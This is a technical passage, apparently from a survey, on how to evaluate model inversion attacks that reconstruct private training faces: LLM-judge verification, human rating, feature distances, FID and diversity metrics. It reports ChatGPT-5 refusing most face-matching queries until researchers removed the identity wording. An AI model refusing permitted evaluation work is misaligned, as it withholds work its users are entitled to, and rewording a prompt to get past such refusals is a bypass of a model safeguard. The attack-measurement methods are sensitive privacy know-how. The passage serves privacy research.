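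Ho and colleagues first checked the judge on real photographs. It accepted 94.9% of CelebA pairs and 93.8% of FaceScrub pairs that showed the same person. It wrongly accepted 8.3% and 4.4%, respectively, of pairs that showed different people. Both datasets consist of celebrities, who may have appeared in Gemini's training data, so Gemini might do worse on people who are not famous.

Some models refuse the task. With the original prompt, ChatGPT-5 refused to answer for 80% of matching pairs and 77% of non-matching ones. After Ho and colleagues removed the wording about identity, it refused fewer than 2% of each and accepted 95.2% of the matching pairs. Counting refusals as "no" under the original prompt would have given a success rate of only 17.5% on the matching pairs. The new wording may also have made the model more likely to accept a pair wrongly. Among the non-matching pairs it answered,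 the rate of wrong "yes" answers rose from 0.4% to 5.6%, although the few pairs it answered at first may not have been typical.

The judge's results are fairly stable. For PPA against ResNet18 on FaceScrub, Gemini 2.0 accepted 28.4% of the reconstructions and Gemini 2.5 accepted 29.1%. With two to five reference photographs, the average was 29.2%, with a variation of 1.8 points. This is evidence that the judge is consistent, not that it is accurate, because two versions of the same model could easily make the same mistakes.

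Judging 71,880 reconstructions cost about $21, at $0.00029 per query. Four human ratings of each image would cost about $23,000, at the 8 cents per rating that Fredrikson and colleagues paid.

For classes other than people, the evaluator has to change the question. For Stanford Dogs, the prompt describes the model as an expert in dog breeds. The judge accepted 90.1% of real pairs of the same breed and 1.3% of pairs of different breeds, and never refused to answer. Ho and colleagues also adapted PPA to CIFAR-100, where the judge accepted 45% of the reconstructions and the evaluation classifier accepted 66%. The 45% is less certain because they validated the judge on known pairs of faces and dogs but not on CIFAR-100.

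### Testing the judge against people

Real photographs are an easy test, because two randomly chosen people often differ in sex, age or hair. A failed reconstruction may get all of these right. Ho and colleagues therefore took 30 reconstructions from each of ten face setups and asked four people to rate each one. They kept the 215 images on which at least three of the four agreed. The judge accepted 95.16% of the images that people had called matches and 22.88% of those they had called non-matches. These percentages fit the following counts:

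| | People: match | People: no match |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: yes | 59 | 35 |
| Judge: no | 3 | 118 |

The judge agreed with people on 177 of the 215 images, or 82%. Answering "no" every time would have matched people's answers on 71%. The judge's rate of wrong "yes" answers is about three to five times as high as on real photographs. That rate is based on 153 non-matches, so it could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 17% to 30%.

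The agreement rule also made the test easier by removing the 85 of 300 images (28%) on which the four raters split evenly. Random guessing would have produced even splits on 37.5%, so the raters clearly found many of the images hard to judge. The remaining labels are probably good, since the judge agreed with nearly all of the "match" labels without having seen them. But an evaluator using the judge on a new attack has to score ambiguous images too, and the judge's error rates on those are unknown.

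The draft's Mechanical Turk results look very different. In most setups, attack accuracy differs by no more than a few hundredths of a point between the two versions of the study, so the workers and the judge probably rated the same images, or nearly the same.

| Attack, target model and private data | Accepted by workers (draft) | Accepted by judge |
|---|---|---|
| PPA, ResNet18, FaceScrub | 67.5% | 28.4% |
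| IF-GMI, ResNet18, FaceScrub | 76.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI, the same, generator trained on artworks | 62.1% | 1.6% |
| PLG-MI, VGG16, CelebA | 75.5% | 73.7% |
| LOMMA, VGG16, CelebA | 72.4% | 79.9% |
| KEDMI, VGG16, CelebA, generator trained on FFHQ | 67.3% | 38.1% |

Workers accepted 62% of the faces from the generator trained on artistic portraits, nearly as many as from the ordinary attacks. The judge may be too strict with painted faces, but careless or lenient workers seem more likely to explain most of the gap. In the four-rater sample, people accepted 62 of the 215 images (29%), whereas the lowest acceptance rate on Mechanical Turk for any undefended setup was 54%. The draft's description of the test doesn't mention repeated ratings of the same image or known pairs to catch careless answers. If workers answered 40% of the questions at random, an attack that never succeeded would score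 20% and a perfect one only 80%.

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, found a similar pattern. They attacked models that answer questions about images, after training them to name the person in a photograph. For four such models trained on FaceScrub, the judge's acceptance rate ranged from 32% to 61%, while the rate for people on Mechanical Turk ranged only from 53% to 57%. Reconstructions from Qwen2.5-VL had the lowest judge score and were the furthest from the private photographs in FaceNet's features (1.13), while those from LLaVA had the highest score and were the closest (0.73). The human scores for these two models were only 2.5 points apart. For dogs, the judge accepted 78% and people 55%, but the workers may not recognise breeds such as the black-and-tan coonhound.

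These comparisons show that the judge is better than single answers from an unchecked crowd, but not that it is better than several attentive raters, whose labels were the only ones good enough to measure its errors.

### Two false-positive rates for the same classifier

Measured against human judgement, the judge had a false-positive rate of 15.13% and the evaluation classifier had a rate of 43.70%. These figures are hard to reconcile with Ho and colleagues' other results. The judge's rate was 22.88% in the four-rater sample, and the classifier's was about 90% for PPA against ResNet18 when the judge supplied the labels.

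Ho and colleagues don't explain the differences. The second comparison probably used a different set of images, or only some of the original ones, because no whole number of images out of 153 gives 15.13% or 43.70%, while 18 out of 119 is 15.13% and 52 out of 119 is 43.70%.

The judge's mistakes cannot explain the whole gap between 44% and 90%. For PPA against ResNet18, the classifier rejected only 8.6% of all reconstructions, so its false-positive rate could be as low as 43.7% only if at most 15% of the reconstructions were non-matches. Even the lenient Mechanical Turk workers rejected 32.5%. With their labels in place of the judge's, the classifier's false-positive rate was still 89%.

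The lower figure must come from images that the classifier rejected more often. Some other attacks produce such images. For KEDMI with an FFHQ generator, for example, the classifier's false-positive rate was between 41% and 52%. If the researchers again discarded images on which raters disagreed, the remaining non-matches would also have been more obvious, and so easier for the classifier to reject. On the images in that comparison, the judge made about a third as many false-positive errors as the classifier. We can't apply either percentage to another attack without checking.

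### Correcting for the judge's errors

The correction for attack accuracy also works for the judge. If J is the share of reconstructions that the judge accepts, t its rate of "yes" answers on true matches, and f its rate on non-matches, the true success rate is

s = (J − f) / (t − f)

With the rates from the four-rater sample, PPA against ResNet18 has a corrected success rate of (28.37 − 22.88) / (95.16 − 22.88), or 7.6%. For PLG-MI against VGG16, the same correction lowers the rate from 73.73% to about 70%. The table also shows the correction with the error rates from real photographs of the same dataset.

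| Attack, target model and private data | Accepted by judge | Corrected, rates from reconstructions | Corrected, rates from real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, ResNet18, FaceScrub | 28.4% | 7.6% | 27% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet18, FaceScrub, generator trained on artworks | 1.6% | −29% | −3% |
| KEDMI, VGG16, CelebA, generator trained on FFHQ | 38.1% | 21% | 34% |
| PLG-MI, VGG16, CelebA | 73.7% | 70% | 76% |

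A success rate cannot be negative, so at least one of the assumed rates must be wrong for the artwork generator. Three of the four defended models would also get negative rates, because their acceptance rates were below 22.88%. If the judge accepts matches more often than non-matches, f cannot be higher than J. For the artwork generator, f is therefore at most 1.6%, while the average over the ten sampled setups was nearly 23%. The judge's error rate varies too much between attacks for a single value to correct them all.

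The correction matters most for attacks that rarely succeed. PLG-MI's corrected success rate is between 70% and 76% with either set of error rates, while PPA's could be 8% or 27%, depending on the set. PPA's rate would be negative too if f were above 28.4%, which is within the margin of error. With the error rates from the four-rater sample, only about a quarter of the PPA images that the judge accepted would be true matches.

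A sample of human labels from each setup avoids the need to borrow error rates. The evaluator runs the judge on all the reconstructions, then asks people to rate a random sample of those it accepted and a random sample of those it rejected. If people confirm a share a of the accepted images and find matches in a share b of the rejected ones, then

s = J·a + (1 − J)·b

Suppose the judge accepts 28% of the images, and people find matches in 60% of 200 accepted images and 5% of 200 rejected ones. The success rate is then 0.28 × 0.60 + 0.72 × 0.05, or 20.4%, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Without the judge, the same number of human labels would give a margin of about 4 points.

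The raters should not know which images the judge accepted. Several people should rate each image, and ambiguous images should stay in the sample, because discarding them would change the population the estimate describes. The evaluator can report the success rate twice, once with tied votes counted as failures and once with them counted as successes. Mixing real photographs of the target and of look-alikes in with the reconstructions shows whether the raters are paying attention and how readily they accept the wrong person.

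## Measuring closeness in feature space and image realism

A distance measure separates reconstructions that nearly match the target from those that look like a completely different person, whereas a yes-or-no verdict counts both as failures. Calculating it for every reconstruction takes little computation. Pixel distances fail when one label covers many photographs, so most evaluators compare the features that a neural network extracts from the images.

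### Three distances

A feature vector f(x) is the list of numbers that a network computes from an image x just before its final layer. In a classifier, the final layer computes the logits as weighted sums of these numbers, so images with similar vectors tend to get the same label. The usual distance between images a and b is ‖f(a) − f(b)‖, the square root of the summed squared differences between their feature vectors.

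The distance to the class centre compares a reconstruction g with the average vector c_y of the private images of class y:

d_centre(g) = ‖f(g) − c_y‖

Measuring distance to the centre favours typical images. If a person's private photographs lie 10 units from the centre on average, a reconstruction at 4 units scores better than most of them. The distance is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also measures some held-out photographs. The benchmark *SoK* adds that each network has its own centres, so the result depends on which network the evaluator uses.

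The distance to the nearest private image is

d_near(g) = min over private images x of class y of ‖f(g) − f(x)‖

An image scores well on this measure if it closely matches any one private photograph of the person, so an unusual pose doesn't lower the score if one of those photographs has a similar pose. Chen and colleagues took the features from the evaluation classifier, which they also used to measure attack accuracy.

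The third distance is the same minimum, computed on features from FaceNet, a face recogniser trained to place photographs of one person close together and photographs of different people far apart. It works on people outside its training data because it does not assign names from a fixed list. It does not depend on the private labels, although such networks are usually trained on celebrity photographs, which may include some of the people in the private data. FaceNet scales every vector to length 1, so distances run from 0 to 2 and squared distances from 0 to 4. A paper should specify which it reports.

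The name "KNN distance" is used for several of these choices. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* computes it on FaceNet features for large images and on the evaluation classifier's features for small ones. One table therefore gives a distance of 0.690 and another gives 1,452, and the two can't be compared.

### How the network changes the ranking

Qiu and colleagues report the nearest-image distance in both kinds of features for 12 attacks on FaceScrub models. For images of 64 by 64 pixels, the two distances put 60 of the 66 pairs of attacks in the same order. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, they put only 29 pairs in the same order and 36 in the opposite order, with one tie. The table shows five of the attacks at the larger size.

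| Attack | Attack accuracy | Distance, evaluation classifier | Distance, FaceNet | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | 7% | 135 | 1.33 | 120 |
| LOKT | 33% | 127 | 1.12 | 128 |
| PLG-MI | 93% | 136 | 0.73 | 118 |
| PPA | 91% | 168 | 0.77 | 46 |
| IF-GMI | 82% | 263 | 0.71 | 48 |

GMI's images are closer to the private photographs than PPA's in the evaluation classifier's feature space, although the same classifier almost never assigns them to the target person. Across the 12 attacks, all five that use a version of StyleGAN have larger distances (168 to 440) than the other seven (127 to 147), even though the other seven all produce less realistic images by FID.

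The length of the feature vectors may explain this. Suppose that real photographs have vectors of length 10, and that two photographs of the same person have vectors with a cosine of 0.3. The distance between them is then 10 · √(2 − 0.6), or 11.8. A poor image that hardly activates the features has a vector near zero, so it is only about 10 away from every photograph. Whenever the cosine between two real photographs is below 0.5, the poor image is closer to each of them than they are to each other. Blurred images have the same advantage here, in feature space, as they had before. FaceNet avoids this problem by giving all vectors the same length.

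LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images at several layers of a network, position by position:

LPIPS(a, b) = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) Σ_h,w ‖ w_l ⊙ (f_l(a)_hw − f_l(b)_hw) ‖²

Layer l has H_l by W_l positions, f_l(a)_hw is the feature vector at position (h, w), scaled to length 1, and ⊙ denotes elementwise multiplication by the weights w_l. The LPIPS weights were fitted to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Two images score as closer when they have similar shapes and textures in similar places. LPIPS tolerates small shifts better than squared error does, but a stranger in the same pose as the reference image can still score as closer than the right person in a different pose.

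LPIPS also comes in versions built on different networks. Li and colleagues' Diff-MI paper compared four attacks in nine set-ups using the AlexNet and VGG16 versions, and the best attack differed between the versions in two of the nine. When the generator learned from FaceScrub and the target was a VGG16 model, Diff-MI scored better than PLG-MI with AlexNet LPIPS (0.3078 against 0.3147) but worse with VGG16 LPIPS (0.5129 against 0.5090). Differences this small are too weak a basis for judging which attack is better.

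### Whether distances are more objective than attack accuracy

Li and colleagues argue that distances and image-similarity scores have fewer sources of error than attack accuracy because they compare reconstructions with the private images directly. Attack accuracy inherits the evaluation classifier's mistakes and depends on how similar that classifier is to the target model.

They are right that attack accuracy is weak in one respect, because the classifier must assign even a stranger's face to one of its classes, whereas a large distance can show that the face doesn't match. But nearest-image distance, LPIPS and FID all depend on a trained network, and Li and colleagues themselves call nearest-image distance "model-specific". Only the pixel scores need no network, but they have worse problems.

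Measuring distance with the evaluation classifier's own features brings back most of the original difficulty. The classifier's label is a simple function of those features, so a misleading pattern that produces the right label must change them, often moving them closer to those of the private images. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* reports attack accuracy and nearest-image distance for four versions of a model, and the order is the same on both measures, from 80.8% and 1,408 to 69.7% and 1,614. Since both measures came from one classifier, the agreement adds little evidence. FaceNet is a better check as long as neither the attack nor the target model uses it. If an attacker included FaceNet in the search, it would become as unreliable as the target model's own score.

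### Turning a distance into a decision

To judge whether a FaceNet distance of 0.77 means that two images show the same person, the evaluator needs a threshold, set on genuine pairs (two photographs of one person) and impostor pairs (photographs of two people). George and colleagues use such a procedure to test how much information about identity is contained in image embeddings. It can also be applied to model inversion.

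1. Set aside people whom the attack will not target, with several photographs each.
2. Measure the distance for genuine and impostor pairs. George and colleagues limit the number of impostor pairs from any two people, so that one pair of look-alikes cannot dominate.
3. Choose the threshold that accepts a tolerable share of impostors, such as 1 in 1,000. This share is the false-accept rate. Record the share of genuine pairs that pass as well.
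4. Freeze the threshold before scoring any reconstruction, and check the false-accept rate again on the people under attack.

The pairs must be scored by the same rule as the attack. If a reconstruction counts as a success when it is close to any of 30 photographs, each impostor must also be compared with all 30. The impostors should include faces the generator produces without the attack, because the generator's style may affect FaceNet's features.

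The number of impostor pairs limits how strict a threshold the evaluator can verify. George and colleagues aim for a false-accept rate of 1 in 10,000, but their CelebA test set has about 6,400 impostor pairs, so a single false accept gives a rate of 1.6 in 10,000. Even with no false accepts in 6,400 independent pairs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4.7 in 10,000. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the evaluator needs about 30,000 pairs with no false accepts, and more if the same people appear in many of them.

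George and colleagues used a more lenient threshold for their reconstruction tests, the one at which false accepts and false rejections are equally common. For the face recogniser ArcFace, this was a cosine similarity of 0.1051. Between vectors of length 1, that is a distance of 1.34, slightly less than the 1.41 between vectors at right angles. A pass rate of a few per cent at such a threshold could come entirely from chance matches. Their protocol also calls for testing reconstructions on a different recogniser from the one under attack, but the published rates average over ArcFace and a second recogniser, AdaFace, even when ArcFace was the target. This may have raised the rates for attacks on ArcFace.

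### What FID measures

The Fréchet Inception Distance compares two whole sets of images. The evaluator passes both through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 everyday categories, and summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of its 2,048 features. With r for reconstructions and p for private images,

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_p‖² + tr( Σ_r + Σ_p − 2(Σ_p^½ Σ_r Σ_p^½)^½ )

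The first term grows when the average features differ, and the second grows when the features vary by different amounts or in different combinations. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_p)² + (σ_r − σ_p)². A set with the right standard deviation but a mean that is off by 0.4 scores 0.16, and so does a set with the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 1, so the score alone doesn't show which fault the attack has.

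Papers use FID to show both that reconstructions look real and that they resemble the private data. Realistic images can still differ from the private data, as sharp FFHQ-style portraits with hair and background differ from tight CelebA crops. A generator trained on the public part of CelebA can also score well against the private part without any access to the target model. Evaluators should therefore measure realism by comparing the reconstructions with real images in the generator's own style. They should measure resemblance against the private images and report how much the attack improves on the generator alone.

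Neither version measures whether a reconstruction shows the right person, because evaluators pool all classes. If an attack reconstructed every face perfectly but attached each one to the wrong name, the pooled set would be the same and FID would not change. In the experiments of Li and colleagues on CelebA with an FFHQ generator, PPA had a better FID than Diff-MI (24.8 against 28.8) but a much lower attack accuracy (20% against 78%). A separate FID for each person would solve the labelling problem, but 30 photographs are far too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features.

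### Small samples, and scoring only the successes

FID is biased upwards when there are few images. For n_r and n_p independent images, the expected value of the first term, computed from sample means, is

‖μ_r − μ_p‖² + tr(Σ_r)/n_r + tr(Σ_p)/n_p

so it is positive even if both sets come from the same distribution. The covariance term adds more. Li and colleagues scored 1,500 face reconstructions, five for each of 300 people, and a covariance matrix estimated from 1,500 images has no variance at all in at least 549 of the 2,048 directions.

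The bias matters especially for KEDMI's version of FID. Chen and colleagues noticed that reconstructions with the right label tended to have a lower FID, so FID partly duplicated attack accuracy. They therefore computed FID only on reconstructions that the evaluation classifier had assigned to the target class, intending it to measure how much further detail a successful reconstruction reveals.

This makes attacks with different success rates hard to compare. Out of every 1,000 reconstructions from VGG16 on CelebA, FID covers only the 210 successes for GMI and the 720 for KEDMI. If both attacks were perfect and all features were independent with variance 1, the true FID would be 0. But the directions in which each set has no variance would add at least 1,839 to the measured FID for the smaller set and 1,329 for the larger. Real features are strongly correlated, so the actual bias is much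 smaller. It still favours the attack with more successes, so the filter replaces one link between FID and attack accuracy with another.

The filter also creates an opposite bias. It discards 79% of GMI's images, presumably the worst ones, but only 28% of KEDMI's. An attack that nearly always fails can still get an excellent score, because only its few successes are measured. The two biases may not cancel out, and false positives still pass the filter.

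Chen and colleagues reported an FID of 52.5 for GMI and 23.7 for KEDMI. When Li and colleagues ran both attacks, they got 28.0 for GMI and 30.5 for KEDMI, and GMI also scored better on the other two target models. The filter may not be the reason for the reversal, because the generators and other settings can differ between the two papers. Qiu and colleagues computed FID on all reconstructions and found that KEDMI scored much better than GMI on small images (61 against 92) and slightly worse on large ones (125 against 120).

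Li and colleagues apply the same kind of filter to the nearest-image distance. In their chest X-ray experiment, GMI's successes were closer to the private images than KEDMI's (a distance of 118 against 129), but GMI succeeded 13% of the time and KEDMI 53%. With 14 disease labels, images labelled at random would succeed 7% of the time, so about half of GMI's successes could be luck.

A fairer comparison uses the same number of images per person for every attack and reports the score both for all images and for successes only. The evaluator can estimate the bias by computing FID between two separate samples of private photographs, each as large as the set of reconstructions, and treat any excess in the reconstructions' FID over that figure as a real difference.

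### When FID prefers the less recognisable images

In *SoK*, DeepInversion had a better FID on CelebA than Inv-Alignment, even though Inv-Alignment's outputs were more recognisable as faces. This is the clearest case against using FID alone. The target model in that comparison was trained on 20,000 photographs, and FID looks even less reliable at the other training-set sizes.

| Training photographs | FID, DeepInversion | FID, Inv-Alignment | SSIM, DeepInversion | SSIM, Inv-Alignment |
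|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 287 | 344 | 0.100 | 0.255 |
| 2,000 | 283 | 244 | 0.110 | 0.312 |
| 5,000 | 273 | 359 | 0.118 | 0.285 |
| 10,000 | 273 | 230 | 0.140 | 0.353 |
| 15,000 | 246 | 362 | 0.150 | 0.336 |
| 20,000 | 235 | 358 | 0.153 | 0.328 |

Inv-Alignment has the better SSIM at every training-set size, but at each of the four steps up to 15,000 photographs, its FID changes by 100 points or more and the FID ranking reverses. Sample size is an unlikely cause, because the benchmark compares as many reconstructions as there are training photographs. Low variety may contribute, since Inv-Alignment's outputs match fewer of the private photographs, but that was also true at 10,000, where it had the better FID. Perhaps the decoder leaves a texture or colour cast that varies between training runs and strongly affects Inception-v3's features, but that a person would overlook. Both attacks'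 reconstructions are also so far from real photographs that FID mostly compares different kinds of failure.

*SoK* justifies using Inception-v3 by arguing that one network for every task makes results consistent. Consistency helps when comparing papers, but it doesn't make the features suitable for faces, because a network can sort photographs into everyday categories without distinguishing one person from another.

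CMMD, a proposed replacement for FID, changes both the network and the formula. It takes features from CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and compares the two sets with the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are features of two reconstructions, and b and b′ are features of two private images. The similarity k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²) is near 1 for similar features and near 0 for very different ones. MMD² is zero when the average similarity within each set equals the average similarity between them. It does not reduce a set to its mean and covariance, and averaging over pairs of different images gives an unbiased estimate of it even from small samples.

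CMMD would therefore remove the sample-size bias from comparisons such as KEDMI's, but not the effect of discarding failures. It would also be a poor measure of identity. George and colleagues trained simple verifiers on several networks' features and set the threshold for a false-accept rate of about 1 in 10,000. With features from CLIP, which CMMD uses, the verifiers accepted between 16% and 20% of CelebA pairs showing the same person, against about 94% with ArcFace's.

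## Measuring diversity and coverage

Attack accuracy, likeness ratings and feature distances all score reconstructions one at a time and then average the results. An attack can therefore score very well by finding one good image of each person and outputting it fifty times. FID compares whole sets of images, but it hardly detects this repetition because evaluators pool all the classes, and a thousand different faces look varied even if each appears fifty times.

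Most attacks optimize each image separately, and Li and colleagues, who proposed DDCS, found that many of these searches end at nearly the same face. This repetition doesn't weaken the claim that an attacker knows what somebody looks like, because one good image of the face is enough. Variety matters for the claim that the attacker recovered many particular photographs. It also matters for impersonation if a security system checks a sequence of images, an example that Wang and colleagues give.

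A diversity score is informative only for reconstructions that show the right person, because a face generator can produce any number of different strangers without access to the target model. The safest procedure is to have people or a multimodal judge remove the failed reconstructions, and then to compare the diversity of the same number of successful ones from each attack.

### Precision, recall, density and coverage

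In 2019, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues proposed "improved precision and recall" for judging image generators. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, added density and coverage. All four measures treat images as points in a network's feature space and draw a neighbourhood around each point. Its radius is the distance to the k-th nearest other image in the same set, so private images get their radii from private images, and reconstructions from reconstructions. For N private images x_i and M reconstructions g_j,

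Precision = (1/M) Σ_j 1[ g_j lies in the neighbourhood of at least one x_i ]

Recall = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ x_i lies in the neighbourhood of at least one g_j ]

Density = (1/kM) Σ_j (number of private neighbourhoods that contain g_j)

Coverage = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ the neighbourhood of x_i contains at least one g_j ]

Precision and density measure how closely the reconstructions resemble the private images, while recall and coverage measure how much of the variety in those images the reconstructions capture.

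Naeem and colleagues added density and coverage because outliers distort precision and recall. A mislabelled photograph in someone's folder is far from all the others, so its neighbourhood is huge, and every reconstruction inside it counts fully towards precision. Density counts how many neighbourhoods each reconstruction falls in, so a single oversized one adds little. Odd reconstructions inflate recall in the same way. When Naeem and colleagues added distorted images to a set of generated CelebA-style faces, recall rose by more than 11% and coverage by less than 2%. They also found that recall was less sensitive to repetition. In a test with ten clusters of data, they moved more and more of the generated samples into one cluster. Recall did not fall until that cluster held 90% of the samples, while coverage fell gradually.

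Unusual real images can still inflate density, as *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) shows with an example. The paper proposes a version of density that limits the radii. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found density unreliable for very large samples, though an evaluator who works one person at a time rarely has samples that large.

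The small samples cause a different difficulty. Naeem and colleagues worked out the coverage to expect when the two sets come from the same distribution:

E[coverage] = 1 − [(N−1)(N−2)…(N−k)] / [(M+N−1)(M+N−2)…(M+N−k)]

Expected coverage is 0.97 with the recommended settings of 10,000 images in each set and k = 5. Suppose an attack outputs 50 perfect new photographs of one person. With the same k, the expected coverage is 0.995 if the person has 30 private photographs, but only 0.68 if the person has 200. A measured coverage of 0.65 would be poor in the first case and nearly perfect in the second, so an evaluator should report the expected coverage beside the measured coverage.

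Coverage can also fail to detect a blur. As with pixels, if photographs vary in many independent ways, two photographs of a person are about √(2V) apart, while each is only about √V from the average of all the person's photographs. The average is then closer to every photograph than any other photograph is, so it lies in every private neighbourhood. An attack that output only this average would have a coverage of 1. Its density would be N/k, or 6 with 30 photographs and k = 5, although a perfect attack has an expected density of 1. Its recall would be 0, because identical copies have neighbourhoods of radius zero. Recall and coverage fail in different ways, so it is worth reporting both.

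PPA's evaluation computes the four measures separately for each class, so that differences between people are not counted as variety within one person. Qiu and colleagues use the same method in their IF-GMI paper, with features extracted by an Inception-v3 network trained on everyday photographs. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub.

| Attack and generator's training data | Attack accuracy | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
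|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, FFHQ | 96.2% | 0.143 | 0.003 | 0.336 | 0.261 |
| PLG-MI, FFHQ | 75.8% | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| IF-GMI, FFHQ | 97.9% | 0.186 | 0.069 | 0.462 | 0.314 |
| PPA, artworks | 62.8% | 0.208 | 0.000 | 0.421 | 0.182 |
| PLG-MI, artworks | 43.8% | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| IF-GMI, artworks | 94.9% | 0.142 | 0.041 | 0.329 | 0.192 |

PPA has an attack accuracy of 96% but a recall of almost zero. Its precision is also low, so the low recall may not mean that PPA repeats itself. The difference in style between FFHQ faces and the private crops could keep the two sets apart even if the faces were varied. PLG-MI with the artwork generator shows the outlier problem. Almost none of its images fall near a private one, yet its recall is higher than PPA's, probably because its images are scattered widely enough for their neighbourhoods to take in a few private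 photographs.

The choice of features matters even more for images unlike everyday photographs. For good-quality generated images of handwritten digits, Naeem and colleagues measured a density of 0.047 using features from a network trained on everyday photographs and 0.491 using features from an untrained network. They recommend untrained networks for images unlike everyday photographs, and this may also apply to chest X-rays.

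### Aiming at the whole distribution

Variational Model Inversion (VMI), the attack by Wang and colleagues, makes variety part of the attacker's objective. Instead of one input vector w for the generator, the attacker looks for a distribution q(w) that minimises

E_q[ −log P_T(y|G(w)) ] + γ · KL( q(w) ‖ p(w) )

The first term is the identity loss, averaged over the images that q produces. In the second, p(w) is the distribution the generator normally draws its inputs from, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far q is from it. KL is zero when q equals p(w) and grows without limit as q shrinks towards a single point, so any positive γ prevents the attack from collapsing onto one image. KEDMI also fits a distribution to each person, but Wang and colleagues point out that its objective has no such term, so in theory the distribution shrinks to a point.

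The best possible q is proportional to p(w) · P_T(y|G(w))^(1/γ). Suppose the generator can produce only two faces, equally likely under p(w), and the target model scores them 0.9 and 0.6. The attack then outputs the higher-scoring face 60% of the time with γ = 1, 98% with γ = 0.1, and 51% with γ = 10.

Wang and colleagues measured the trade-off on CelebA. They modelled q as either a Gaussian (bell curve) or a more flexible normalising flow, a network that transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one. The VMI rows below use a StyleGAN generator.

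| Attack | γ | Attack accuracy | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | – | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| VMI, Gaussian | 0 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| VMI, Gaussian | 0.001 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| VMI, Gaussian | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| VMI, flow | 0 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| VMI, flow | 0.001 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| VMI, flow | 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.98 |

For the Gaussian version, raising γ to 0.1 nearly doubled recall and cut attack accuracy by more than half. Coverage stayed at 0.98 throughout. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is less sensitive than recall, and they average the two into a single "diversity" score.

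By that score, GMI (0.52) is almost as diverse as the flow version of VMI with γ = 0 (0.54). Yet the evaluation classifier recognised the right person in only 7% of GMI's images, compared with 58% of VMI's. The classifier makes mistakes, but a gap this large suggests that much of GMI's variety comes from images of the wrong people. The extra recall of VMI at γ = 0.1 may also come from wrong faces, because Wang and colleagues computed recall over all the images, including the failures.

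Even among correct faces, some of the variety comes from the public photographs. StyleGAN's early layers mostly control the shape of the face, and its later layers mostly control lighting and shading. Wang and colleagues found that VMI changed the early layers most and generally left the later ones closer to their usual distribution. So a set of reconstructions may show a person in varied lighting that the generator learned from photographs of other people. Here too, the generator-alone control shows how much the target model contributed.

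### Coverage by nearest match

The benchmark *SoK* defines coverage differently. It assigns each reconstruction g to the nearest private image of the same class, f(g), and counts the private images that receive at least one reconstruction:

coverage = |{ f(g) : g in D_rec }| / |D_tar|

This definition needs no k or neighbourhoods, but it also has no distance limit. Every reconstruction has a nearest private image, however little the two have in common, so meaningless patterns can score well. With 20,000 CelebA photographs and SSIM as the measure of closeness, Fredrikson's original pixel search reached 54.8% coverage, although its output looks like noise. PLG-MI, which produces recognisable faces, reached 18.5%. When squared error replaced SSIM, PLG-MI scored higher, with 13.5% against 10.1% for the pixel search.

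A simple calculation shows why noise does so well. Suppose a person has 20 photographs, and each of 20 reconstructions is equally likely to match any of them. The expected coverage is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. It is lower if some photographs are matched more often than others. Even an attack that drew perfect new photographs of the person, independently of the private ones, would have an expected coverage of at most 64%. The table compares this figure with SSIM coverage for a VGG16 network, always using as many reconstructions as photographs.

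| Photographs per person | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 100% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 6.7% | 5% |
| Matches spread at random | 100% | 75% | 67.2% | 65.1% | 64.5% | 64.2% |
| Pixel search | 100% | 72.2% | 57.9% | 57.8% | 57.3% | 54.8% |
| GMI | 100% | 66.8% | 50.5% | 44.1% | 40.5% | 38.3% |
| PLG-MI | 100% | 60.4% | 37.0% | 26.2% | 21.8% | 18.5% |

Coverage falls for every attack in the table as the training set grows. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the attacks capture general information about a class rather than the details of single photographs. The two generator-based attacks fit that reading, since their coverage falls far below the level for random matches, so their images cluster around a few photographs.

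But part of the fall is arithmetic. With one photograph per person, coverage is automatically 100%, and random matching alone would bring it down to 64%. The number of matched photographs per person rises, from 1.2 of 2 to 3.7 of 20 for PLG-MI and from 1.3 to 7.7 for GMI, though the attacks also produced ten times as many images for the larger set. In a separate test with DeepInversion, Wen and colleagues found that producing more reconstructions raised coverage considerably without improving their quality. Coverage figures are comparable only when the number of generated images and the number of photographs are both the same.

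The obvious fix is to count a match only when the distance is below a threshold, calibrated the same way as for FaceNet distances. Removing poor reconstructions also makes the choice of measure less important. When Wen and colleagues removed them, the correlation between coverage by SSIM and coverage by squared error across the benchmark's attacks rose from 0.429 to 0.993.

### DDCS

Li and colleagues designed the Diversity and Distance Composite Score to measure sample-level leakage. It combines the number of private images that have a match with the closeness of those matches. The evaluator supplies the private images, the reconstructions, a distance d and a constant c.

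1. Give every private image an empty list.
2. For each reconstruction, find the nearest private image and write the distance in that image's list.
3. For each private image with at least one entry, compute 1/(a + c), where a is the average of the entries. An image with an empty list gets 0.
4. Add up these values and divide by the number of private images. The result is DDCS_avg.
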